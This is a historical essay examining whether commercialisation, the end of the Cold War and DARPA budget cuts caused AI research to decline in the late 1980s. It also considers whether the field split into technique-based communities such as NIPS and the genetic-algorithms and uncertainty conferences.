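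Commercialisation could also have changed which topics researchers chose, an effect that paper counts could miss. Knowledge acquisition was the slow work of getting rules out of specialists. Senator dates the first AAAI papers on it to 1986, and in 1987 the organisers grouped the subject with machine learning. Customers badly needed a solution to this problem, so commercial demand may well have drawn researchers to it. But how a machine can acquire knowledge is also one of the most basic questions in AI, so researchers who chose it for commercial reasons were not necessarily wasting their time.

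### Whether the failures gave AI a bad name

Academics had put their reputations behind the products. Feigenbaum and other well-known Stanford professors backed Teknowledge, but its standard demonstration was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine for a meal. Curt Monash, who helped the company raise money, recalls in Software Memories that he suggested a more serious demonstration and the company said it lacked the resources. Buyers who learned about AI this way could reasonably blame the professors when their own systems disappointed them.

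Weinreb describes a "huge backlash around 1988" against expert systems, and says that both the industry and "certain academics" had overhyped them. Investors remembered it for years. Phillips reports that most of them avoided AI companies in the early 1990s, and that Winston's connection with the MIT laboratory may have made it harder for Ascent to approach venture capitalists. But some investors had been sceptical from the start. At a 1983 MIT colloquium, the venture capitalist Frederick Adler called AI "faddish".

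According to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a dissertation based on interviews with researchers, companies that still wanted to use the methods in the 1990s had to stop calling them AI. AI researchers also tried to protect themselves by saying that expert systems had never been proper AI, which suggests they thought the companies' troubles could hurt them.

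None of this shows that the agencies paying for research made the same judgement. Schwartz's stated reasons for cutting AI at DARPA were about the methods and the computers, not the companies. The crash surely helped make AI unfashionable, which made grants harder to get, but Haigh does not quote an official who rejected a proposal because a company had failed.

Chuck Williams, a co-founder of Inference, told Phillips that many AI companies got into trouble in early 1987 because the government was losing interest in paying for their projects. He also thought that government sponsorship had created an artificial market for their tools. Public money had therefore helped to create the companies whose failure might later have discouraged public funders. This makes it difficult to treat commercialisation as an independent cause of the fall in research money.

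### Relational databases

Database research did not suffer when the young technology was commercialised, so commercialisation alone is not enough to damage research. A relational database stores information in linked tables and lets people ask for what they want without specifying how the computer should find it. In the 1970s many people doubted this could be practical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, then built working prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned the idea into products.

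Haigh points out that expert systems followed much the same path as databases at about the same time. Both technologies earned their inventors Turing Awards. But the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Databases were also among the subjects recognised by Turing Awards in the years when AI received none.

This is good evidence against a general rule that start-ups ruin research fields. It also weakens Winston's advice against building a business around a technology, since a relational database is as general a tool as an expert-system shell. Customers could learn to use databases with staff they could afford, but few companies could keep the specialists that expert systems needed.

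Winston could answer that commercial work took AI researchers further from their field's basic problems than it took database researchers. A database researcher who studied customers' problems, such as how to find records faster or prevent two people from changing the same one, was working on the field's central problems. An AI researcher who helped a company configure computers was learning much less about how people understand a story. The comparison is therefore consistent with a narrower claim, that commerce distracts researchers when the problems customers will pay for are far from the basic ones. Winston probably meant something like this, but he would still need evidence that many researchers had moved from basic problems to saleable ones, and Senator's counts don't provide it.

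### Research inside companies, then and now

There were important exceptions to McCarthy's complaint about companies, though hardly anyone at the time counted their work as AI. IBM began studying speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its large computers. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs developed neural networks that read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the company NCR put the technology into cheque-processing machines. Haigh's later column treats both projects as important to the AI that followed.

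These companies were as commercially motivated as Teknowledge, but they could wait longer for results. IBM could fund a program that took all night to process one sentence, while a start-up with impatient investors needed something to sell that year. Minsky likewise recalled that large companies in the 1950s had given researchers time to work on long problems.

The present boom is commercial on a much larger scale. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with estimates of about $1 billion in 1985. Companies now do much of the leading research, and he says that commercial interest and the cost of equipment have drawn researchers out of universities. When Work interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers in 2016, the press was already asking whether company laboratories were taking too many people from universities. Yet AI has progressed faster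 since then than in any earlier decade.

Researchers' attention has moved quickly too. Senator found two papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles at the 2023 AAAI conference, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Expert systems never came close to that, so the 1980s rush to a commercially attractive subject was mild if judged only by how many people joined it.

The comparison shows that researchers can move to companies in large numbers without slowing the field, as long as the companies pay them to do research, and that a field can progress rapidly while academics follow a commercial fashion. It can't show that the 1980s companies were harmless, because most of them hired people to apply what was already known. It also might not have persuaded Winston, who judged progress by how well the field understood human intelligence.

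### Records that would settle the question

Staff lists from the MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon laboratories between about 1978 and 1995 would show who left, when, and whether they returned. Records of the first jobs people took after earning doctorates in AI would be even more useful. If the share joining companies rose sharply between 1982 and 1986, and most of those people never published research again, Winston's claim would look much stronger. The same figures for database researchers would show whether this pattern was unusual to AI.

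To test the effect on attention, someone would have to classify every paper at the main conferences by a single rule, total the results for each year, and compare what the founders in Phillips's histories published before and after they started their companies. Surveys from the period might also help. Work cites a 1990 survey in which Rappa and Debackere asked more than 700 AI researchers how the excitement about neural networks had affected their choice of topic. A similar survey about expert systems, conducted in 1985, would have been ideal.

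The best evidence of the effect on reputation would be the reviews and internal letters that DARPA and the National Science Foundation kept on proposals they rejected between 1986 and 1992. Schank's fear that research would suffer for business failures came true if reviewers often mentioned failed products or bankrupt companies, but probably did not if they wrote mainly about weak methods or tighter budgets.

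## Did research money fall because the Cold War ended?

DARPA made its best-documented cuts to AI before the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The official responsible made them because he thought the research lacked new ideas. Winston's second explanation was that sponsors lost interest in open-ended research as the Cold War ended, and began to ask for short-term goals and demonstrations, but sponsors had been impatient long before 1989. The end of the Cold War may still have held down military funding for basic AI research in the 1990s.

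Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) gives the fullest account of what DARPA did. The agency commissioned the book but withdrew its support before they had finished. The new head of its computing office had worried that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files, and found many of their best documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements. They had little reason to flatter DARPA, though they depended heavily on interviews with people who had run the programme.

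### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1980s, believed that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good computer researchers short of money and equipment. He pictured the new programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and the software would lead to military uses that nobody could yet specify. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think he could sell this plan to the Pentagon or Congress. He wanted named products and a timetable.

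While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan. The new version promised the army a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, the air force a computer assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage battles. Kahn had expected research to lead to applications, but the new plan relied on the applications to drive the research. Kahn supplied the timetable Cooper wanted, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document.

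The requirements for the vehicle show how much progress the planners assumed. The vehicle had to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, navigate by landmarks, inspect a target and report back. The planners thought this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applying rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the new one had to be at least 70 times as fast. The vision system needed a computer at least 250 times as fast as those available. The planners had acknowledged in a July 1983 draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", whose timing is hard to predict.

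Researchers doubted these claims but liked the money. DARPA was adding it to the existing computing budget, so nobody lost a grant to pay for the programme. According to Roland and Shiman, commentators in the field treated the exaggeration as DARPA's problem and did not worry that a failure might damage the reputation of everyone in computing. The plan called for about $600 million in its first phase, and DARPA spent just over $1 billion in all.

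The Cold War helped to secure this money. Reagan was increasing military spending, and in his draft of May 1983 Kahn had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival that made the programme necessary. But many members of Congress found Japan's Fifth Generation project more alarming than the Soviet Union, so DARPA could cite two threats, and the end of the Cold War removed only one of them.

### The self-driving vehicle

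Martin Marietta, a defence contractor, built the vehicle and tested it near Denver. The vehicle had to pass a series of public demonstrations, the first in May 1985, and the company's engineers had little time to try software that might not work. University groups were writing vision programs intended for the vehicle, but they used different computers and programming languages, so the programs were hard to combine. Carnegie Mellon built its own van, Navlab, for experiments. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second.

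The vehicle was improving by 1987. That summer a team from the aerospace company Hughes had it drive across open country, around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route it had chosen from a digital map. No autonomous vehicle had done this before. At its formal demonstration in November it reached 20 kilometres an hour on a road, averaged 14, and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8. It had met that year's targets but was still far from driving at 60 kilometres an hour across country.

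A panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the next day. Takeo Kanade, who led the vision work at Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said they spent much of their effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for the next show. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it, and running it would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one. One officer dismissed it as huge, slow and, because it was white, an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

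This is good evidence that demonstrations can get in the way of research, as Winston said. The engineers gave up experiments to be ready for a demonstration. But this happened between 1985 and 1987, in a programme that DARPA had justified partly by the Soviet threat, and a panel that included researchers got the demonstrations stopped.

### The deficit cuts of 1986

DARPA's computing budget first fell because the federal government was trying to reduce its deficit. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the budget by 1990. Congress had also just cut military research. Between January and July 1986 the budget of DARPA's computing offices fell 31%, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

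Military competition with the Soviet Union made this worse. Reagan exempted the Star Wars missile defence programme from the automatic cuts, so other defence programmes took larger ones. James Tegnalia, acting director of DARPA until January 1986 and influential there afterwards, was more interested in weapons than in computers. Roland and Shiman describe the director's office repeatedly taking money from computing for projects it favoured, including a $40 million programme to improve American armour relative to Soviet armour. A less intense Cold War might have left more money for AI at that point.

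Funding for AI held up better in 1986 than funding for most of DARPA's other computing research. Within Strategic Computing, money for AI fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. Money for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to $20.7 million over the same period. The managers of the AI projects spread the cuts evenly, so Carnegie Mellon, for example, got one experimental vehicle instead of five. Deficit reduction therefore delayed AI research but did not cause the much larger cut that followed.

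The funding cuts may have done more harm to companies. DARPA's computing offices lost almost a third of their money just before the troubles of early 1987. Chuck Williams of Inference blamed those troubles on the government's waning interest.

### Jacob Schwartz's judgement

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, the month of the vehicle's last big demonstration. He compared DARPA to a swimmer who struggles towards a chosen destination whatever the current. He would rather be a surfer, who waits for a good wave. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. DARPA's budget was tiny by comparison, and Schwartz thought the agency could make a difference only where a technology was already advancing.

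He did not think AI was making progress. Slow computers were one obstacle, but he thought the larger one was a lack of ideas that would work on bigger problems, and that extra money would not produce those ideas. He said that trying to reach AI with current methods was like trying to row to the moon, and that adding more rowers would not help.

Schwartz visited the laboratories DARPA was funding and asked researchers to justify their work. At Carnegie Mellon, they gave him a half-hour presentation on the progress they had measured over three years in speech recognition, self-driving and language. He told them he saw no improvement. When they asked what he meant, he said he "didn't see any new ideas". One of them concluded that they would have failed whatever they had shown him. But Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly, even though Schwartz liked expert systems less than any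 other part of AI.

Schwartz then cut the budget. According to Roland and Shiman, the computing office's funding for AI and robotics, counting both Strategic Computing and basic research, fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Strategic Computing's total budget peaked at $132 million in 1988, so Schwartz was not simply passing on a general cut, although the total dropped below $100 million by 1990.

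Schwartz gave more money to some kinds of AI, including speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests, and Navlab. He also started programmes in machine learning and in "neural modelling", which drew on neuroscience and reflected his growing interest in neural networks. These choices look better in hindsight. He was mainly moving money away from hand-written rules, so it is hard to call him an enemy of AI.

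Schwartz put what spare money he had into parallel computers, which split a task among many processors. He had worked on one and had applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it, so he was not a neutral judge between AI and computer design. But scientists were asking for such machines, which could be very useful for forecasting the weather or designing aircraft even if they were too slow for AI. In 1987 Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on computer design, proposed a programme to build computers that could perform a trillion operations a second. Roland and Shiman describe the programme as Strategic Computing without AI.

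That proposal contributed to a government-wide programme in high-performance computing. For the 1992 financial year, the White House asked Congress for $638 million for this work across all agencies, $149 million more than the year before. President Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act on 9 December 1991, less than three weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The government was willing to spend more on computing research as the Cold War ended, but the plans behind this programme had left out AI since 1987.

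### Which came first

The American government's 1989 budget year ended on 30 September, almost six weeks before the Berlin Wall fell. Schwartz also left DARPA that September. Roland and Shiman mistakenly put the fall of the Wall in the summer of 1989, but most of the cuts came before even that date.

His successor, Barry Boehm, started in November 1989. Boehm had been sceptical of AI, but visits from Feigenbaum, McCarthy, Schank and other leading researchers helped convince him that the field depended on DARPA. He restored the money that Schwartz had cut, with the approval of Craig Fields, by then DARPA's director. Fields had pressed Schwartz to cut AI even further, but then changed course and restored much of the 1991 budget for basic AI research. So DARPA's AI budget fell while the Cold War was still on and began to recover as it ended, the opposite of what Winston's explanation predicts.

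Roland and Shiman report that the cuts came from the deficit, competing weapons projects, and Schwartz's low opinion of the research. Winston could still reply that the Cold War was winding down before the Wall fell. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles, and by then the American military build-up had levelled off. An official who expected the Cold War to end might have lost interest in military AI a year or two early.

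DARPA was also not the only sponsor. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a history of federal support for computing in 1999. One chapter, the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Federal money for AI research | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
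| Total, with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Total, without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA, basic research only | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Civilian agencies, basic research only | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |

Without Strategic Computing, total research money peaked in 1987 and fell by 4% the next year. The first row shows no fall before 1989, but this is misleading. The difference between the first two rows is close to the whole budget of Strategic Computing, and much of that budget went on chips and computer design.

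The totals also hide a large shift between sponsors. DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell by $8 million, or 18%, in 1988, while civilian agencies added $8.5 million. The country was spending as much on basic AI research as before, but a laboratory that relied on DARPA, as MIT's did, could still have been in serious trouble. Winston's impression of research funding may have been accurate for people in his position but wrong for the field as a whole.

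### Sponsors' patience before 1989

Winston complained mainly about the terms of funding, which had been very generous in the 1960s. DARPA's computing office, founded in 1962, gave large sums to a few laboratories and let them decide what to do. An MIT project on sharing computers among many users had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

Congress began to end this arrangement in 1969, during the Vietnam War. The Mansfield Amendment barred the military from paying for research without a clear relationship to a specific military function. The amendment did not last long, and some DARPA officials thought they would only have to rewrite their project descriptions. But in *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), the National Research Council argues that the amendment, and the public mood behind it, shortened how long military sponsors would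 wait for results. By 1975 the Defense Department's support for mathematics and computer science had fallen to its lowest level in two decades.

Other pressures had the same effect. Lawrence Roberts, who became head of the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, so DARPA had to defend it to the Pentagon and Congress. Researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and a panel reviewing DARPA's programme raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office, returned to run it in 1974 and found that it had changed. George Heilmeier, who came from industry to direct DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wanted useful applications. One programme manager remembered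 "tremendous pressure" to produce work that at least looked as if it would soon be useful.

The change Winston described was therefore real, but most of it happened in the middle of the Cold War, and the Vietnam War had more to do with it than the end of the Cold War did. Winston had reason to know this, since he was Phillips's source for the switch to project funding. She thinks that switch helped push researchers into business, so it must have come before the boom.

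Strategic Computing brought much more money, on stricter terms. Applied work made up 58% of federal spending on AI in 1984 and 69% in 1988. All Strategic Computing work was counted as applied, however basic it was, but the applied share of the remaining spending also rose, from 22% to 46%. The National Research Council reports that some AI researchers came to regard the 1980s as "years of distraction", because the emphasis on demonstrations had committed them to overly concrete promises.

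DARPA became less patient in the last years of the Cold War, as its project to build an assistant for air force pilots shows. In 1986 a presidential commission recommended that the agency build more prototypes. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed gave a very successful demonstration of an experimental assistant. Shortly afterwards DARPA ordered the team to stop exploring and deliver a low-risk product that could go into an existing aircraft. Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who worked on the project, said the team no longer had the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". The team turned to more conservative methods, and no assistant of this kind had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

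Schwartz only partly fits this story. He expected results after three years, but steady, measured progress did not impress him, and he asked for new ideas. That is closer to what a patron of basic research would ask for than to what Winston complained about. If Schwartz was right that existing methods could not be scaled up, paying the same laboratories to continue using them would have done little for science.

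### Money after the Cold War

The 1990s fit Winston's account better, because this time research money fell after the Cold War ended. Defence budgets fell slowly after 1989, and attempts to reduce the deficit put further pressure on science funding. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which paid for its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a cut of 37% before adjusting for inflation.

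The fall in the information sciences budget is weaker evidence than it looks, because that budget also paid for software and microelectronics, and AI's own loss could have been larger or smaller. DARPA was also spending about $60 million in 1995 on an applied programme in intelligent systems and software. Some of the basic research may have moved there, which would have changed its terms, as Winston said, but reduced its funding by much less.

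Meanwhile, the National Science Foundation, the main civilian sponsor of basic computing research, was spending more. Its budget for information, robotics and intelligent systems rose from $17 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1996. Prices rose by nearly 40% over those years, so the real increase was about a third. From 1991 to 1996 the foundation added $9 million, less than the $13 million that DARPA cut from information sciences.

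AI also lost ground to other kinds of computing at the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The budget of its computing directorate more than doubled between 1987 and 1996, but most of the increase went to supercomputers and networks, and the share for information, robotics and intelligent systems fell from about 15% to 12%. Total federal funding for computer science research grew in real terms between 1989 and 1995. The end of the Cold War can help explain why the military had less to spend, but it cannot easily explain why AI got a smaller share of a growing civilian budget. The disappointments of the 1980s and the success of the internet probably both contributed.

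The armed forces stayed interested in AI as the Soviet threat faded. In 1990 they used DART, a planning program from Strategic Computing, to help move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Military interest in robot vehicles also grew after the war, and DARPA started new programmes to develop them.

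According to the National Research Council, computer scientists in general did complain in the 1990s that federal agencies preferred safe, short-term work, and they blamed demands for greater accountability. AI researchers could have made much the same complaint in 1975, while the Cold War was still under way. At most, these figures support the claim that the end of the Cold War prolonged a decline in DARPA's basic AI research that had started for other reasons, and perhaps cut short the recovery that Boehm had begun.

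### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The timing of AI funding in Britain suggests that the end of the Cold War was not the main cause. If it had been, funding in other countries allied with the United States should have held up until about 1990 and then fallen. But Lighthill's report damaged British AI in 1973, sixteen years before the Berlin Wall fell. The Alvey programme restored funding in 1983 as a five-year response to Japan, so its money was already due to run out before the Wall fell.

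Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, but it had been planned from the start to last ten years. Its aims were civilian, so the collapse gave the Japanese government no particular reason to end it. The project probably affected American funding more than the Cold War affected the project. By the time it ended, it had improved Japan's computing research, but Japan had not overtaken the United States, and Roland and Shiman say that the American lead in AI had grown. People asking Congress for AI money in 1993 could therefore no longer point to Japan or the Soviet Union as a threat.

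South Korea's AI funding rose steadily over these years, which shows that the slump in the United States and Britain did not have to spread. But the rise provides little evidence about the effect of the Cold War's end, because South Korea still faced a hostile North and was catching up in many technologies at once. A more useful comparison would be a country that had a large AI programme by 1985 with little military funding. Japan comes closest, and its main programme ran to its planned end.

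### The budgets that would settle it

The existing figures do not form a reliable series because they measure different things. The National Research Council puts DARPA's funding for basic AI research alone at $44 million in 1987. Roland and Shiman put the computing office's funding for AI and robotics at $47 million that year. About $23 million of Strategic Computing's money went to AI, which would leave only about $24 million for basic research. Some of the gap may come from work funded by other DARPA offices or from different definitions of AI.

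The most useful data would be DARPA's annual spending on AI from about 1975 to 2000, adjusted for inflation, with one definition of AI throughout and basic research separated from applied. After DARPA withdrew its support for the book, Roland used a freedom of information request to obtain 48 pages listing what Strategic Computing had spent between 1983 and 1993. Someone could start by sorting those entries by subject and doing the same for the agency's basic research budget.

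If the end of the Cold War caused the cuts, DARPA's spending on other basic research, such as new materials, should have fallen at about the same time as its spending on AI. If AI spending instead fell two years earlier and much further, the cause was something particular to AI.

One could test whether sponsors became less patient by recording how many years each contract ran, whether it required a demonstration, and whether it funded a laboratory or a named project. If Winston was right about the timing, contracts should have become noticeably shorter and more specific after 1989. But given the history of the Mansfield Amendment and Heilmeier's DARPA, most of that change would probably show up in the 1970s.

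## When AI research split into communities built around techniques

The conferences that Winston complained about began between 1985 and 1987, so he was right about the decade. The earliest began before the AI companies got into trouble, and all of them began before DARPA's large cuts to AI, which means the cuts can't have caused the split. It is less clear that a single field broke up, because mainstream AI had excluded some of these researchers since around 1970.

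### The first meetings

*ICGA 1985* (Grefenstette, 1988) collects the papers from the first International Conference on Genetic Algorithms, held at Carnegie Mellon from 24 to 26 July 1985. The conference then met every two years. According to SIGEVO's *ICGAs*, it merged after its seventh meeting with a conference on genetic programming, a related method that evolves whole programs.

Two weeks before the Carnegie Mellon meeting, another group had met in Los Angeles for the first conference on Uncertainty in AI. Its founders felt that the rest of the field was not giving probability theory a fair hearing, according to Parsons (1994) in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*. Most AI researchers thought that probabilistic methods needed too much data and computing for realistic problems. The early AI theorist Ray Solomonoff called the organisers "a protest group", in a passage quoted by the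 blog post *Funny AI history fact*. A comment under the post, apparently by a member of the group, names John Lemmer and Peter Cheeseman as the founders. They planned to meet alongside AAAI's conference, so they evidently wanted to persuade the rest of the field, not leave it. A workshop on AI and statistics had also first met in Princeton that April, according to AISTATS's *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics 1985*.

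Neural network researchers started two conferences in 1987. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, then at the company TRW, and Bart Kosko persuaded the San Diego section of the IEEE, a large society of electrical engineers, to hold one there from 21 to 24 June. Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, explains that the IEEE did not let local sections run international conferences, so it formed a committee of ten of its specialist societies to sponsor this one. The ten covered subjects such as circuits, communications, signal processing and robotics, but did not include the IEEE's computer society.

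The other conference, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS, met in Denver in November. It grew out of a workshop that Yaser Abu-Mostafa organised at Caltech in 1982 to discuss John Hopfield's new neural network model. Fesenmaier, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, reports that 75 people came to that workshop, about 150 came to a meeting in 1986, and about 600 came to Denver, including biologists, mathematicians and engineers as well as computer scientists. Abu-Mostafa ran the Denver programme. Ed Posner, the general chairman, had good connections in the IEEE's information theory group, which sponsored the meeting. That is why the name contains "Information Processing" and not "Computation", according to Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*.

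AAAI's conference drew just under 5,100 people to Seattle that summer, by Stone's count, far more than the first NIPS drew to Denver four months later. But researchers and teachers made up only about 22% of attendees in AAAI's 1988 survey. If the share was the same in Seattle, about 1,100 of them went, and NIPS drew more than half as many scientists. The uncertainty conference stayed much smaller, with 151 attendees even in 1993.

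### Techniques and problems

Winston objected to communities that formed around techniques, but not to the older ones that formed around problems. Computational linguists founded their own society in 1962, and the main American conference on computer vision first met in 1983. Senator found that even AAAI sorted its papers by task in 1987, under headings such as planning and natural language.

A community built around a problem can change its methods without breaking up. For example, Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research by about 1992. But researchers who attended a conference on genetic algorithms would have had to move to a different one if they lost faith in the technique.

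Haigh's finding that two general conferences gave way to about a dozen supports Winston less than it first appears to. Haigh's examples are robots, neural networks and computer vision, and only neural networks are a technique. He also describes the early 2010s, so his count doesn't show when the change happened.

Some of Winston's examples fit his complaint better than others. Genetic algorithms fit best, since they are a single method. Neural networks are also a technique, but IEEE's *Conference Announcement* for San Diego listed sessions on vision, robotics, speech recognition and "knowledge processing". An attendee would have heard about more kinds of problem than at a conference on vision, but only about one way of solving them.

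The uncertainty conference formed around a problem, and its early participants disagreed about which techniques to use. *UAI '85* (Kanal and Lemmer, 1988) includes a paper by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, which lets statements be true to a degree. Zadeh argued that probability was not enough to deal with uncertainty in AI. Chandrasekaran, who spoke at the Austin panel, co-wrote another paper in the volume, comparing uniform and task-specific ways of handling uncertainty in expert systems. Parsons, who was not a probabilist, recalled heated debates in the early years. Probabilists and non-probabilists were still talking in 1993, when the conference opened with tutorials so that participants could understand each other's formalisms.

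Some research crossed between the communities. *A Connectionist Algorithm for Genetic Search* (Ackley, 1985) brought ideas from neural networks to the first genetic algorithms conference. In the same year, *Multi-Objective Learning via Genetic Algorithms* (Schaffer and Grefenstette, 1985) was presented at the International Joint Conference on AI, the other big general meeting. The 192 papers in ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1991* include another on genetic algorithms. A few papers can't show how common this was, but they show that the general conferences had not excluded genetic algorithms.

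The newer communities also joined together. In 1992 the IEEE's neural network council held a forum on genetic algorithms and neural networks, with 82 attendees, and a conference on fuzzy systems, with 512. In 1994 it brought neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary methods together at one congress in Florida, under the name "computational intelligence". By then the main division seems to have been between traditional AI and a loose group of engineers' methods. That is simpler than the many small territories "Balkanization" suggests, but it could still have kept apart people who needed each other's ideas.

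### A survey of AAAI's 1990 papers

A good measure of the split would be how often researchers cited work from other communities. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) provides a cruder measure. It classified 150 of the 160 papers at AAAI's 1990 conference by their purpose and their means of convincing readers.

The papers fell into two groups. In 104 of them, which Cohen called model-centred, researchers defined a formal model or an algorithm and usually illustrated it with an abstract puzzle, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In 37 system-centred papers, they built a larger program, usually for a more realistic task. Only eight papers did both, and one did neither. The groups differed in other ways too:

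| | Model-centred | System-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Reported repeated trials on a task | 33% | 59% |
| Demonstrated performance, among papers with repeated trials | 91% | 36% |
| Analysed the work in any way | 79% | 43% |
| Gave hypotheses, follow-up tests, or unexpected or negative results | 22% | 11% |

Cohen concluded that if AI was splitting, it was more because researchers used different research methods than because they studied different subjects. A paper on logic and a paper on neural networks could both be model-centred, so his division cuts across the one Winston described.

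Cohen's results still matter to Winston's argument because they show what researchers did at a general conference. A program that combined vision and language to understand a scene would have been system-centred work, which was scarce and badly tested. About 41% of the system-centred papers offered no more than a single example. Keeping everyone at AAAI would not by itself have produced good research on broad problems. But Cohen's survey covers one year and depends on one reader's judgement, so it can't show whether the field was more divided in 1990 than in 1980.

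### Complaints from the field's leaders

Rodney Brooks, who succeeded Winston as director of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained of fragmentation twenty years before Winston's talk, in a 1991 paper that Haigh quotes. He wrote that nobody talked any more about reproducing the whole of human intelligence, and that there was instead "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Brooks and Winston agreed that the field had lost sight of its goal, but Brooks objected to the way researchers had divided the problem, whatever techniques they used. He wanted them to build complete robots that coped with the real world as insects do.

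Ronald Brachman, AAAI's president until July 2005, worried about both kinds of division. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) described a common view that AI had been a unified field 25 years earlier and had since become a loose set of specialities whose researchers had little interest in one another's work. He thought the worst consequence was that nobody would study how the parts worked together, even though components that are not intelligent by themselves might produce intelligent behaviour in combination. Bobrow (2005), another former president, similarly wrote in *AAAI* that AI's most important challenge was to build large systems from modules that used different methods.

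Brachman's successor, Alan Mackworth, remembered the early unity less fondly. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, Mackworth (2005) wrote that AI had established itself by "vigorously attacking and excluding" rivals such as pattern recognition, neural networks and probability theory. If he was right, the field had seemed unified in 1980 partly because it had left out people who disagreed. His account is more believable than his claim in the same article that AI researchers now focused "on problems, not on hammers", because he was admitting a fault on his own side. He made the claim about hammers for the society's 25th anniversary, and Winston evidently still disagreed with it six years later.

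By 2022 the complaint had faded, at least at AAAI. In *Presidential Address*, Selman (2022) told its members that deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, was "reunifying our field".

### Whether disappointment caused the split

Haigh reverses Winston's explanation, arguing that the division resulted from the decline. In his view, AI became more varied after the boom because researchers had lost faith in the formerly dominant approaches, which left room for new ideas.

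The dates are evidence against this explanation of how the conferences began. When the uncertainty and genetic algorithms researchers first met in July 1985, Symbolics was about to have its best year for sales and DARPA's AI budget was rising. The uncertainty group founded its conference because mainstream researchers were too confident in their own methods. The neural network researchers had new results to discuss. Marks credits the surge of interest in the late 1980s mainly to Hopfield's papers, and also to the 1986 work on training multilayer networks.

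Haigh's explanation better accounts for how the new communities grew. Neural networks took off just as expert systems lost favour. The IEEE published more papers on neural networks in 1988 than in the three previous years combined. It launched a journal for them in 1990, and submissions tripled the next year. Work cites an estimate that publications on neural networks rose tenfold between 1980 and 1990. Some of this growth would surely have happened anyway, since the new training method solved a problem that had held the technique back for years. But students choosing a subject in 1988 had a reason to avoid expert systems that had not existed in 1984.

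Disappointment also changed the research presented at the general conference. Senator writes that case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one, dominated AAAI's 1990 conference. Researchers hoped it would overcome some of the faults of expert systems.

*How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (Sloman, 2006) combines the two explanations. Sloman thought AI had been breaking up since the 1970s, at first just because it was growing. Researchers struggled to follow even their own area, so they formed smaller groups with their own conferences and journals. Most had come to AI from another discipline and had to catch up quickly, often by reading only what their supervisors read.

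Sloman argued that extravagant predictions then failed, and researchers wrongly blamed the failures on their tools or mechanisms. Each failure started a new fashion, such as neural networks or evolutionary methods, and each fashion left behind another group of researchers who knew little about the other groups' work. If he is right, slow progress divided the field by technique, and the division could then have slowed progress further.

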